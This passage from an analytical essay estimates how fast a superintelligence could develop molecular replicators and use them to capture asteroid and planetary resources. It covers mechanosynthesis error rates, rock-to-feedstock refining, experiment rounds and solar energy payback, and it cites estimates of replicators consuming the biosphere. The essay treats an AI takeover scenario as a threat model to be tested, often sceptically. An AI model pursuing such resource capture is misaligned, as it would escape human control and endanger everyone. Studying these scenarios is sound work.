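At the present success rate of 93 per cent, or about one error in 14 steps, a sequence of 100 steps without checking would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. The minimal assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take about ten million steps, and an even chance of a perfect result would require an error rate of about one in 14 million.

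Checking makes this much less daunting. CBN's researchers already inspect the site after every approach, and if they could undo every mistake, a 93 per cent success rate would mean they needed only about eight per cent more attempts. But the repairs would have to be extremely reliable, because even if they could fix 95 per cent of mistakes, a permanent one would still occur about every 290 steps. They have shown they can pick up a stray silicon atom, which is easier than removing a carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place.

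A more practical approach might be to build small blocks and throw away the bad ones. If 95 per cent of mistakes were repaired, about 70 per cent of 100-step blocks would be perfect. The assembler would then need about 100,000 good blocks and a way to detach and join them.

Speed is a bigger gap. Cowie and colleagues do not give a time per transfer. Turner (2025), in *Estimating the cost to build a diamondoid replicator*, assumed that CBN could place six atoms in an eight-hour working day, but gave no source for the figure and was writing before these papers appeared. At that rate, 20 million atoms would take about 9,000 years. Turner also allows a minute for the microscope's positioning system to settle after a move. Each of CBN's transfers involves several moves and images, so one transfer a minute would already be a considerable improvement. The table assumes that rate for a single microscope,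 and compares it with the speed that a machine would need to copy itself in a day:

| Machine | Atoms | Transfers per second to copy it in a day | Time for one microscope to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arm, without base or controls | 4 million | 23 | 4 years |
| Minimal assembler in *Nanosystems* | 20 million | 116 | 19 years |
| Freitas and Merkle's assembler with a vacuum enclosure | 204 million | 1,200 | 190 years |
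| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 1 billion | 5,800 | 950 years |

These figures are generous, because they assume that every transfer adds two atoms and that nothing else takes any time. Turner counted the reactions in three computed building sequences, including those that only prepare the surface, and found between 1.5 and 4 reactions per atom. At that rate, the job would take three to eight times as long.

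The last two columns measure different things. A microscope would have to build only the first assembler. After that, the doubling time would depend on how fast the assembler's arms worked, and the arms in Drexler's design would in theory perform a million operations a second. The slowness of today's microscopes therefore affects development time but is little guide to how fast a finished replicator could copy itself.

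Laboratories could also shorten the work by using more microscopes. At one transfer a minute, about 7,000 of them could place 20 million atoms in a day. Turner notes that researchers have fitted four into one vacuum chamber near CBN's operating temperature, so 7,000 would need more than 1,700 chambers. Software could run the microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. But the microscopes would make thousands of separate pieces, which somebody would still have to assemble.

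Supplying the tools would be easier for a laboratory than for a replicator. Each molecule delivers one carbon pair and is then spent, so the minimal assembler would use up ten million of them. They would fit on a patch of silicon about a third of a millimetre across, even if spaced 100 nanometres apart to keep their images separate. CBN's chemists make the molecules in glassware from commercial chemicals and purify them before use. A replicator would have to make its own tools or recharge the old ones, as Freitas and Merkle's computed set was supposed to do, and it would need a source of sufficiently pure carbon.

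## From purified feedstock to raw asteroid rock

The best-known designs for molecular replicators start from ready-made chemicals. The minimal assembler in *Nanosystems*, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, floats in a solution of molecules that chemists would prepare by ordinary synthesis. Each molecule has a reactive part at one end and a handle of several dozen atoms at the other. Freitas and Merkle's own later assembler floats in octane, a component of petrol, and gets its carbon from dissolved acetylene. To copy itself, it also needs 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms for the new tool tips. Freitas and Merkle would supply these atoms in specially prepared "vitamin" molecules.

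An asteroid instead contains silicates (minerals made of silicon, oxygen and metals), sulphides and metal. Freitas and Merkle warn against the "fallacy of the substrate", which is describing a replicator without saying what it feeds on. A robot can copy itself by inserting a fuse into another robot that lacks only the fuse, but only if somebody supplies the nearly finished robots. They also describe a 1960s experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave viral RNA the enzyme and building blocks it needed for copying. Within 70 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The short version copied itself extremely fast in the test tube but could not survive outside it.

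Drexler's factory likewise needs a supply of prepared chemicals to copy itself in one hour, and a replicator on an asteroid would have to make those chemicals itself.

### From rock to feedstock

Turning rock into feedstock takes several steps:

1. **Breaking the rock.** Meteorites have already crushed the surface of the Moon and similar bodies into loose debris, called regolith. Gillett (1997), in *Implications of Molecular Nanotechnology for Space Resources*, suggests that this could be ideal feedstock. Deeper down, the machines would have to break solid rock.
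2. **Separating the minerals.** Mines on Earth do this with water, gravity and air. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, considers it much harder than digging. Magnets and electric fields could replace water in principle, but they work poorly on fine, clinging, electrically charged dust.
3. **Removing oxygen.** Most of the silicon, magnesium and aluminium in rock is bonded to oxygen. Freeing a kilogram of silicon or aluminium takes at least 30 megajoules, however good the machinery. Carbon is often easier, because much of it occurs as graphite or organic matter.
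4. **Making the feedstock molecules.** Acetylene contains as many hydrogen atoms as carbon atoms, but a diamond-like product needs far fewer. Freitas and Merkle's assembler gets rid of the extra hydrogen by exporting it as octane, which also carries away carbon. If the product were pure carbon, 44 per cent of the carbon taken in would leave as octane. That hardly matters in a laboratory, but a replicator in space would have to break up the octane and use it again.
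5. **Disposing of the residue.** Whatever the machines cannot use has to go somewhere that does not block further digging.

### How much rock a kilogram of machinery needs

The asteroid figures below are rounded values for meteorites, most of which are fragments of asteroids. The figures for Mercury come from Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), and the carbon figure for the Earth's crust comes from Freitas. The last column assumes that the machines recover every atom of carbon.

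| Source | Main contents by weight | Carbon | Rock per kilogram of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-rich asteroid | oxygen 46%, iron 18%, silicon 11%, magnesium 10% | 2–5% | 20–50 kg |
| Stony asteroid | oxygen 35–40%, iron 19–27%, silicon 17–19%, magnesium 14–15% | about 0.1% | about 1,000 kg |
| Metallic asteroid | iron about 90%, nickel 5–10% | usually 0.1% or less | 1,000 kg or more |
| Mercury's surface | silicates, with magnesium 8–17%, aluminium 5–10%, iron 0.6–1.7% | 1–3% | 33–100 kg |
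| Earth's crust | oxygen 47%, silicon 28% | 0.032% | about 3,100 kg |

Nitrogen can be a scarcer ingredient than carbon. Freitas lists the composition of three components from Drexler's designs. One of them, a device for fine movements, is 58 per cent carbon and 25 per cent nitrogen, while a carbon-rich meteorite might contain 3.5 per cent carbon but only 0.3 per cent nitrogen. A kilogram of these devices would need about 16 kilograms of such rock for the carbon and 84 for the nitrogen. The tin for Freitas and Merkle's assembler is less of a problem. A kilogram of assemblers would contain about two milligrams of tin, roughly as much as a kilogram of carbon-rich meteorite, although the machines would still have to find it.

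The effect on doubling time depends on how fast the machines can process rock. Suppose that a carbon-based factory makes its own weight in an hour and that the rock is 2 per cent carbon, as on Mercury's surface. Each kilogram of product then takes 50 kilograms of rock. If the mining and refining equipment takes *t* hours to process its own weight of rock, every kilogram of factory needs 50*t* kilograms of equipment. The factory has to copy that equipment as well as itself, so

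**doubling time in hours = 1 + 50*t***

Carbon machinery also could not use the whole of Mercury. Even if the planet were 2 per cent carbon all the way down, which is generous, a one-kilogram seed would use up the carbon after about 72 doublings. The table gives the time this would take if energy and heat set no limit:

| Time for equipment to process its own weight of rock | Doubling time | 72 doublings |
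|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | under 2 hours | 5½ days |
| 10 minutes | 9 hours | 4 weeks |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 5 months |
| 10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 years |
| 1 day | 7 weeks | 10 years |

To finish in four weeks, the equipment would have to dig up, break and refine its own weight of rock every ten minutes. On a stony asteroid with 0.1 per cent carbon, it would have to do so every 30 seconds to double at the same rate. Drexler's arm could place its own weight in atoms in about ten seconds, so molecular machinery may be capable of such speeds. But the arm receives a known molecule in a known position, and nobody has calculated how fast such machinery could take apart a mixed rock.

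Other equipment might be needed too. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1980 NASA study's warning that each machine added to fill a gap in a self-copying factory may create new gaps, which need still more machines. Marinko thinks the hardest parts to make would be items such as semiconductors, precision bearings and wire insulation. Freitas and Merkle argue that molecular manufacturing largely avoids this problem. A machine that makes microchips takes about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, whereas Drexler's arm would need only seconds to produce its own weight in parts. This is a good answer for microchips, but it assumes the feedstock is ready.

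Waste could slow growth further. Freitas and Merkle point out that replicators can keep growing exponentially only if they have room to spread and can dispose of their waste freely. Six-sided units that spread across a surface without moving can double for only five generations before their neighbours block them. After that, only the units at the edge can copy themselves. Starting at many separate sites postpones the problem. On an asteroid a kilometre across, the machines could throw waste into space at less than walking pace. Launching waste from Mercury would take about nine megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, launching the 49 kilograms of waste left after extracting one kilogram of carbon would take over four times as much energy as Freitas allows for building a kilogram of machinery. Piling up the waste would take less energy, at least until it covered the fresh rock.

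### Replicators that feed on nature

Freitas's 2000 study is the most detailed analysis of molecular replicators that feed on natural material. It concentrates on living things because they supply both carbon and energy. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, roughly 700 times the share in the Earth's crust, and releases energy when burned. Freitas expected ordinary rock to be a much poorer target because it contains little usable energy.

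The smallest replicator in the study has about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited them, its descendants would use up the carbon in the biosphere in a little over two hours, but waste heat would stretch this to months or years. The 100-second figure applies only if the food has the same composition as the machine. Otherwise, Freitas multiplies the copying time by the shortfall in the scarcest element. The machine parts he examined contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, while living tissue contains about 0.2 per cent, so even on the richest natural food available, copying could take up to 41 times as long, or more than an hour.

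The effect is stronger for airborne machines. Freitas considered replicators a micron in radius made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. They could collect enough nitrogen and oxygen from the air in about a second each, but would need nearly three and a half hours to collect enough carbon. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone, because most larger designs also use heavier atoms.

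The closest case to an asteroid is Freitas's "gray lichens", machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen that would live on bare rock and run on sunlight. Freitas expected energy to limit their growth more than materials would. If they covered all the land on Earth, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, converting about the top centimetre of the ground in that time. But this estimate uses 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's figure for carbon-rich products. Machines made of oxides might need less energy, and at 10 megajoules per kilogram the time would fall to about three months. Freitas did not design such a machine, so nobody knows which energy figure is more accurate.

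Real lichens can penetrate solid rock, dissolving minerals to a depth of up to a centimetre. Some bacteria live on the energy released when iron in rock oxidises, but Freitas notes that this gives them only 0.75 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 16 from burning glucose. Mining companies already use bacteria to release metals from ore. Finely ground gold concentrate typically spends four to six days in stirred tanks, while heaps of copper ore take months or longer. If a replicator's tanks weighed as much as the rock inside them and held it for five days, the formula above would give a doubling time of about eight months on Mercury. Microbes therefore show that molecular machinery can extract elements from rock, but not that it can do so in minutes, and they need water.

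### Sorting atoms instead of melting rock

Gillett, a geologist, argues that refining is expensive because today's methods are crude. To make zinc, for example, a smelter roasts zinc sulphide into an oxide, heats the oxide with carbon to about 1,000°C and condenses the zinc vapour. Heating all that material takes a lot of energy, and more is wasted as the ore gets poorer. Molecular machinery could instead pick out the desired atoms one by one at ordinary temperatures.

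The laws of thermodynamics support this argument. For an element mixed evenly through a solid, Gillett's formula for the entropy of mixing implies that

**minimum work per mole = RT × ln(1 ÷ x)**

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *x* is the element's share of the atoms. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to separate out a kilogram of carbon is about 0.7 megajoules if 3 per cent of the atoms are carbon, 1.4 if one in a thousand is, and 2.9 if one in a million is. The thousandfold drop between the last two cases only doubles the minimum. Elements in rock often form separate grains, and then the minimum is practically zero.

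So separation need not use much energy, but the formula leaves out the energy needed to break chemical bonds. According to Shubov, a simple electrolysis plant uses about 80 megajoules to produce a kilogram of aluminium. Removing the oxygen takes at least 30, so even perfect machinery could not cut the energy to much less than half. The savings would be largest for scarce elements that need little chemical treatment, such as carbon in the form of graphite.

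The formula also doesn't account for how fast the machines could work. Atoms inside a rock cannot reach a sorting device until something frees them. Gillett's examples from biology all involve air or liquids. Plants take carbon dioxide from the air, and diatoms, which are microscopic algae, extract silica dissolved in seawater at a few parts per million. Drexler's sorting rotors also work on a liquid.

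Gillett suggests dissolving the rock first. During the Second World War, an experimental process extracted magnesium from olivine, a common silicate, by dissolving it in strong acid. This could work in space, but a kilogram of magnesium-rich olivine takes about a kilogram of hydrogen chloride to dissolve. If a replicator dissolved 50 kilograms of olivine for each kilogram of machinery and lost just 1 per cent of the acid, it would have to replace half a kilogram of acid per kilogram of machinery. The hydrogen to make that acid would be hard to find on dry bodies.

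Gillett describes several devices that might do the sorting, including membranes and molecules that bind particular metals, but not a complete system that turns rock into feedstock. In 1980, Freitas prepared an element-by-element balance for a self-copying space probe, which covered 84 elements. But Freitas and Merkle report that it left out nanotechnology and gave a doubling time of 53.7 years. A molecular replicator would need a similar balance, with a rate for each step.

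### Building with what is common

The other way to deal with the shortage of carbon is to use less of it. Gillett proposes building with silicates, since silicon and oxygen are abundant in almost every rocky body. The bonds between them are strong and directional, and silicates can link into solid networks at room temperature, even in water. In *Notes on a Molecular Nanotechnology of Silicates*, Gillett calls silicon on its own unpromising, and *Transition-Metal Oxide Frameworks* adds other metal oxides as possible materials.

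Building with silica instead of carbon would greatly reduce the digging. Silica is 47 per cent silicon by weight, so a kilogram of silica machinery would need less than three kilograms of rock from a stony asteroid, compared with about 1,000 for a kilogram of carbon machinery. If the equipment took ten hours to process its own weight of rock, a factory that could copy itself in an hour from purified feedstock would double in about 27 hours using silica, but would take more than a year using carbon. The minimum energy that thermodynamics requires is also very low, because the rock and the product are both oxides and most of the oxygen does not have to be removed.

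The calculations behind the one-hour factory are for diamond-like parts, not silicate ones. Quartz is only about a tenth as stiff as diamond, and Drexler's error rates depend heavily on stiffness. A quartz arm about 1.8 times as thick could be equally stiff, but it would be heavier. A silicate replicator would also need conductors, motors and tools made of something else. Neither Gillett's proposed family of materials nor Freitas's gray lichen scenario includes a design for such a machine.

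A factory that combined diamond and silicon-based materials might work better. The arms in Drexler's factory would make up only about 0.3 per cent of its weight. If only the arms had to be diamond, about three kilograms of rock from a stony asteroid could supply the carbon for a kilogram of factory, roughly as much rock as the silicon would require. That would remove most of the disadvantage of scarce carbon, but somebody would have to develop two kinds of molecular construction and make them work together.

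## How quickly a superintelligence could develop the technology

Nobody has designed a complete carbon or silicate replicator, so a superintelligence would have to design, test and build one before it could capture any space resources. The fourth premise is that it could do this in days or weeks. Laboratory work is still far from a replicator. The largest pattern CBN has reported building from carbon pairs contains 18 carbon atoms.

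Most people who expect fast development still expect it to take longer than the premise allows. Yudkowsky and Soares do not give a figure. One AI 2027 author has defended three months as a real possibility, and Cotra expects a year or two. Sceptics generally expect years of laboratory work, even with very capable AI.

### The case for fast development

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, and it could also run many copies of itself at once. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of their online supplement, they point out that it takes decades to raise and train a person, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto every computer it has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They also expect a superintelligence to start with existing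 factories and laboratories rather than wait to build its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

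The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose scientists spend a month interpreting each result and planning the next test, then a week running it. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the month to about four minutes, but each test would still take a week, so research would go only about five times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to cut the week as well. It could do this in several ways:

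- finding the answer in data that somebody has already collected
- inventing a quicker test that is just as reliable
- running many quick, less reliable tests at once
- testing several things in one experiment and untangling the results afterwards
- building equipment that runs experiments faster
- designing a device that works whichever answer is correct, and skipping the test

Repeating quick tests could save a lot of time. If a quick test is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests will be wrong less than once in 2,000 tries. But 25 tests on the same contaminated surface could all give the same wrong answer.

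Designing for every possible answer works best when there are few unknowns. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers gave GPS satellites two clock settings, one with a correction for relativity and one without. A molecular machine would involve many more unknowns. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and it would be hard to make one machine that worked for all of them.

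They also use Einstein to show how much a good thinker can learn from old data. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory on starlight during the 1919 eclipse. This is a good example of needing few experiments, but Einstein's task was not very similar to building a nanofactory. He was looking for one general law, while the designer of a nanofactory would mostly know the laws already and would need to know how thousands of particular parts and surfaces behave.

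The Human Genome Project is a closer comparison because it required a great deal of laboratory work. Researchers expected it to take 15 years and finished two years early. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the researchers were able to map most of the genome in the last two years because their methods and equipment had improved. So the work can go very fast once the right equipment exists, but the project took more than a decade to reach that point.

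Better design can also reduce how much has to be built. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Drexler's rough sketch of a manipulator arm, which would have needed millions of atoms, with a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine that needed only 2,596. At two atoms a minute, a microscope would take about four years to build the arm but less than a day to build the smaller machine. The smaller machine would still need a base and controls, and nobody has yet built a solid part of even that size. But people cut the number of atoms more than a thousandfold through design alone, and a superintelligence might find many more such savings.

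The three-month argument combines all these advantages. The AI systems would first improve themselves until they were vastly better than human scientists, and would work out as much of the theory as they could. They would then run only the most useful experiments, in parallel, perhaps at thousands of laboratories around the world. The AI 2027 author who proposed this thought its probability was between 5 and 50 per cent. The author admitted that it sounds like science fiction, but argued that nuclear weapons and mobile phones would have too, a few decades before they existed.

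In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra thought superhuman AI systems might take one year or a couple of years to take over physical production, including making chips and gathering raw materials, but was very uncertain about how hard this would be. If developing nanotechnology required that new industrial base, some of that time would have to pass first. If existing laboratories were good enough, the AI systems could work on both at the same time.

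### What AI has already made easier

In 1981 Drexler proposed protein design as a route to machines that could position reactive molecules. Protein design proved very difficult, and progress was disappointing for about 40 years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed this obstacle. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein will fold into, and other AI systems can design new proteins.

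In 2008 some sceptics claimed that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding, because a protein's final shape depends on a delicate balance of many weak forces. AI systems far short of superintelligence have since become very good at predicting these shapes. Those who think development could be fast reasonably take this as a warning against assuming that a calculation is impossible because people find it hard.

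But AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein structures that experimenters had already measured. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable database, and CBN has published results for only a few reactions on silicon. A superintelligence might learn much more from each result than AlphaFold did, but it would still need laboratories to produce more results.

Drexler still expects a long chain of developments, starting with engineered proteins and going through several more generations of materials and devices. He thinks design will limit the pace, so better AI should speed up the whole process, but he does not estimate how long each generation would take to build and test.

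In 2026, AI also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November, and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Results like these make it easier to believe that a superintelligence could do centuries of design work in a week.

AI's successes in mathematics and programming are weaker evidence about laboratory work. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program without anyone preparing a sample, so an AI system can make a mistake, find it and try again many times in an hour. To test a new molecular tool, someone has to make the molecule, attach it to a surface and try it. AI may be excellent at planning such experiments, but we can't infer from its success in mathematics how many it would need or how long each would take.

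### How far simulation could replace experiments

The laws that govern atoms and electrons are well known, so in principle a computer could work out how any molecular machine would behave. The difficulty is the amount of calculation. In quantum mechanics, the state of a group of electrons depends on the positions of all of them together. If a computer allows *K* possible positions along each of the three dimensions, then describing *N* electrons directly takes

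**K³ᴺ numbers**

A pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, the basic unit of table salt, has 28 electrons. Storing their wavefunction on a grid with only ten positions in each dimension for each electron would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In practice, chemists usually use approximations such as density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons rather than every combination of their positions. In its standard form, the computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. If a calculation for 100 atoms took one minute, the same method would take about 15 billion years for the 20 million atoms of Drexler's minimal assembler.

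A designer would not need to simulate the whole assembler like this. Electrical engineers use detailed physics to understand a transistor but treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. A superintelligence could likewise study each small part in detail and use a simpler model for the complete machine. For parts that only turn or slide, it could use molecular mechanics, which treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs and runs much faster. Drexler thinks that existing software of this general kind can easily model the machinery.

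That approach works less well for the reactions that build the parts, because the bonds themselves change. The approximations also have errors that can be larger than the difference between success and failure. For example, the tool that Freitas and Merkle first expected to place its carbon pair only one time in five succeeded every time in a later, more advanced simulation. CBN's real tool, which has a different design and works on silicon, usually leaves its carbon behind, although the calculated bond strengths slightly favoured the opposite result.

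AI may reduce these errors. Researchers have trained AI models on accurate quantum calculations to predict the forces between atoms much faster than the calculations themselves can. One model trained on crystals also worked well for liquids and gases. It is harder to know whether to trust such a model for a reaction unlike anything in its training data. A superintelligence could check the prediction with a more accurate calculation if the system were small enough. Otherwise, it would need an experiment.

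Experiments also run into problems that have little to do with the theory. Moriarty's group spent ten months trying to do mechanosynthesis on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. Years of calculations about placing carbon on diamond had not shown how hard it would be to see whether the carbon was there. When the group's microscope tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. On silicon they could often restore the tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface, so they switched to it and made much better progress.

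A superintelligence might have chosen silicon from the start, since it could have read everything published about both surfaces. It would be much less likely to foresee problems that nobody had yet run into.

In an online debate about how much thought alone could achieve, one participant imagined a team of 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers. They would have perfect memories, a billion years to think and 10³⁰ computer operations for simulations, but could run almost no experiments. The participant gave them about a 40 per cent chance of working out how to build molecular nanotechnology, and thought a superintelligence might be more capable.

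An opponent who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's technology thought the team would certainly fail. The opponent compared their task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which no amount of thinking can reveal. This comparison goes too far, because the behavior of molecules, unlike the number of fingers, follows from known laws. The opponent's better argument was that some results in the chemical literature are wrong, and a team that cannot repeat the experiments has no reliable way to tell which.

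Even if the 40 per cent figure is right, it doesn't support development within weeks. At 10,000 times human speed, a billion years of thought would take 100,000 years, and a month would provide only about 830 years of thought. A superintelligence that developed the technology in a month would therefore have to think far better than the imaginary team, or do experiments that the team couldn't.

Another participant in these debates guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that a million superintelligences with access to laboratories could produce some kind of very powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. If a superintelligence saved time by choosing an easier material, the factory might take longer to copy itself than the one hour Drexler calculated, because his figure depends on very stiff parts.

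A computational physicist who reviewed the diamond research in 2023 was much more pessimistic, guessing that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research and doubting that a million superintelligences could invent one in a year. The necessary laboratories alone might take more than a year to build. The physicist also wrote that researchers had failed to place a single pair of carbon atoms. CBN has since done this on silicon, so the lower levels of the problem were easier than the review suggested.

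Supporters have made worse mistakes by predicting the technology too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Neither that forecast nor the 60-year one assumed a superintelligence, but both show how little anyone knows about how much work is involved.

### Estimating how hard the technology is

In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that this ignorance is a general weakness in debates about the future of AI. Researchers have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to develop. Epoch AI proposed that some people should try to do so in three steps:

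1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State what the AI can do. This includes how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take, or what resources they would need.

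How quickly a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology depends heavily on how the technology is defined, and also on what equipment is available. A machine that copies itself in a bath of prepared chemicals would need much less development than one that copies itself from asteroid rock. If a billion AI workers had to share one microscope, they would soon run out of useful work.

Epoch AI accepts that nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, but suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI workers that each match the best human experts. If these workers could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones could too. A superintelligence might still succeed where the human-level workers failed, but the exercise would show which extra abilities it needed.

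Estimates of this kind have sometimes worked well. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide communication by satellite about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI, which gives these examples, acknowledges that it picked successful ones. Both men also showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting how long it would take.

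A rougher method is to take forecasts of how long human researchers would need and speed them up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, the decade that Drexler and Phoenix once thought sufficient for a powerful version of APM would shrink to one year, and the physicist's 60 years to six. Cotra's year or two is near the short end of this range. Shortening ten years to two weeks would require progress about 260 times faster than the human pace, in the laboratory as well as on the computer.

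### Counting rounds of experiments

A simple model can show what development within weeks would require. If thinking takes almost no time, then

**development time = number of sequential rounds × time per round**

In each round, the laboratory prepares a test, runs it and reads the result. The superintelligence needs that result before it can choose the next test. A thousand tests run at the same time count as one round.

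| Sequential rounds | One hour each | One day each | One week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 4 days | 3 months | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 19 years |

Only three of these nine cases finish within four weeks, and two of those need one-hour rounds. With one-day rounds, a superintelligence would have to succeed within 28 rounds, compared with about 90 in the three-month argument.

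Running many tests in parallel reduces the number of rounds needed when the problem is to search through alternatives. Suppose there are a million possible designs for a tool. If each round of tests eliminates nine tenths of the remaining designs, finding the best one takes six rounds. If a much larger laboratory can eliminate 99.9 per cent in each round, it takes only two. This is one of the strongest reasons to expect a well-equipped superintelligence to work much faster than human researchers.

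Parallel tests help less when one device is needed to build the next. The laboratory cannot use an arm to make a better arm until the earlier one works. If there are 20 such stages, the average number of rounds is 20 divided by the chance that each attempt succeeds:

| Chance that an attempt works | Average rounds for 20 stages | At one week per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | nearly 4 years |
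| 50% | 40 | 9 months |
| 90% | 22 | 5 months |
| 100% | 20 | just under 5 months |

Greater intelligence makes each attempt more likely to work, and the gain is large at first. Nobody knows how many stages the development would take. If it took 20, for example, even a superintelligence that never made a mistake would need 20 rounds of building and testing, unless it found a route with fewer stages. To finish in four weeks, it would have to complete each round in an average of 34 hours.

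The time per round is also uncertain. CBN's microscopes can repeat a known reaction without new equipment, but a new tool requires making and purifying a new molecule and preparing it on a surface, which probably takes days or weeks today. Robots could do this around the clock and keep many molecules in stock, so some rounds would need no new chemistry.

Later rounds could be slower or faster. Testing a complete assembler would require building one first, and even 7,000 microscopes, each placing two atoms a minute, would need a day to place its 20 million atoms. But each generation of devices might work as better laboratory equipment for the next. If an early arm could make a thousand placements a second, with two atoms per placement, it could place those 20 million atoms in under three hours. Fast development depends heavily on having such equipment early.

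Hour-long rounds of development are much easier to imagine near the end, when molecular machines can build and test other molecular machines, than at the beginning, when the work depends on ordinary chemistry and microscopes. A total of several months to a few years therefore seems easier to defend than days or weeks, although this estimate could be too long if there is a short route that nobody has thought of.

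A replicator meant for an asteroid would also need equipment to break and refine rock. The superintelligence could develop this equipment at the same time as the molecular arms and test it on meteorites. But it would still have to test the whole system together, and one successful copy would not be enough, because small faults might build up from one generation to the next. If the system took a day to copy itself, checking ten generations would take ten days. If the tenth generation failed, the superintelligence would have to correct the design and spend another ten days testing it.

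## Energy, heat and travel limits that apply to any machinery

Even after a superintelligence had a replicator that passed its tests, the machines would need energy to copy themselves, a way to get rid of heat, and time to travel to their target. The fifth premise is that none of these requirements would make capture take longer than days or weeks.

### How fast solar panels can repay their energy

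Energy payback time is the time a power system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If an industry runs on solar panels and puts every joule into making more of them, then

**doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time**

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. In 2026 Damon Binder designed a system that would do so in days. He has a doctorate in physics and works at the funder Coefficient Giving, according to Forethought. Epoch AI could think of no other public study of this kind. Binder left out atomically precise manufacturing, so his results show what abundant robot labour could do without it.

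His panel is a plastic film that rolls out across the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the steel staples that hold it down. Its two light-absorbing layers are each half a micron thick. It would last one year instead of twenty-five, which is long enough if the industry doubles every few weeks. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in 28 hours.

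Cables, converters and batteries lengthen the payback. It is 1.7 days if nearby factories use the power only in daylight, and 10.4 days for a system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. The factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing industry cannot spread that cost over decades. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy in the metal it has made equals the energy in the cell. Binder's growth rate per day, *r*, satisfies

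**1 = *T* × *r* + *C* × *r*²**

where *T* is the payback time in days and *C* measures the energy tied up in factories. For the system with batteries and the long line, *T* is 10.4 and *C* is 154. That gives growth of about 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in the supply chain raise it to 16 days. Across four versions of the system, the shortest possible doubling time ranges from about 9 to 23 days. These are limits for the energy supply, and Binder thinks that robots and computer chips could take longer to double.

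He doubts that nanotechnology would help much if it still had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because batteries and wires would face the same physical limits. If it did everything locally, the thickness of the panels would determine the doubling time, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

Nanotechnology might help most with the factories. In the daylight-only system, *T* is 1.7 and *C* is 77, which gives a doubling time of 6.7 days before any delays. If the factories took almost no energy to build relative to their output, the doubling time would fall to 1.2 days. Drexler's arms, which could place their own weight in atoms in seconds, would nearly meet that condition.

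Space also has no night. The table assumes that Binder's panel always faces the Sun and converts 25 per cent of the light. An astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. The last column adds a kilogram of other machinery for each square metre of panel, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the figure Freitas used.

| Location | Power per square metre | Payback, panel alone | Payback, panel and 1 kg of machinery |
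|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny site on Earth | 40 W | 28 hours | 30 days |
| Mercury's orbit | 2,270 W | 30 minutes | 13 hours |
| Space at 1 AU | 340 W | 3.3 hours | 3½ days |
| Middle of the asteroid belt (2.7 AU) | 47 W | 24 hours | 26 days |

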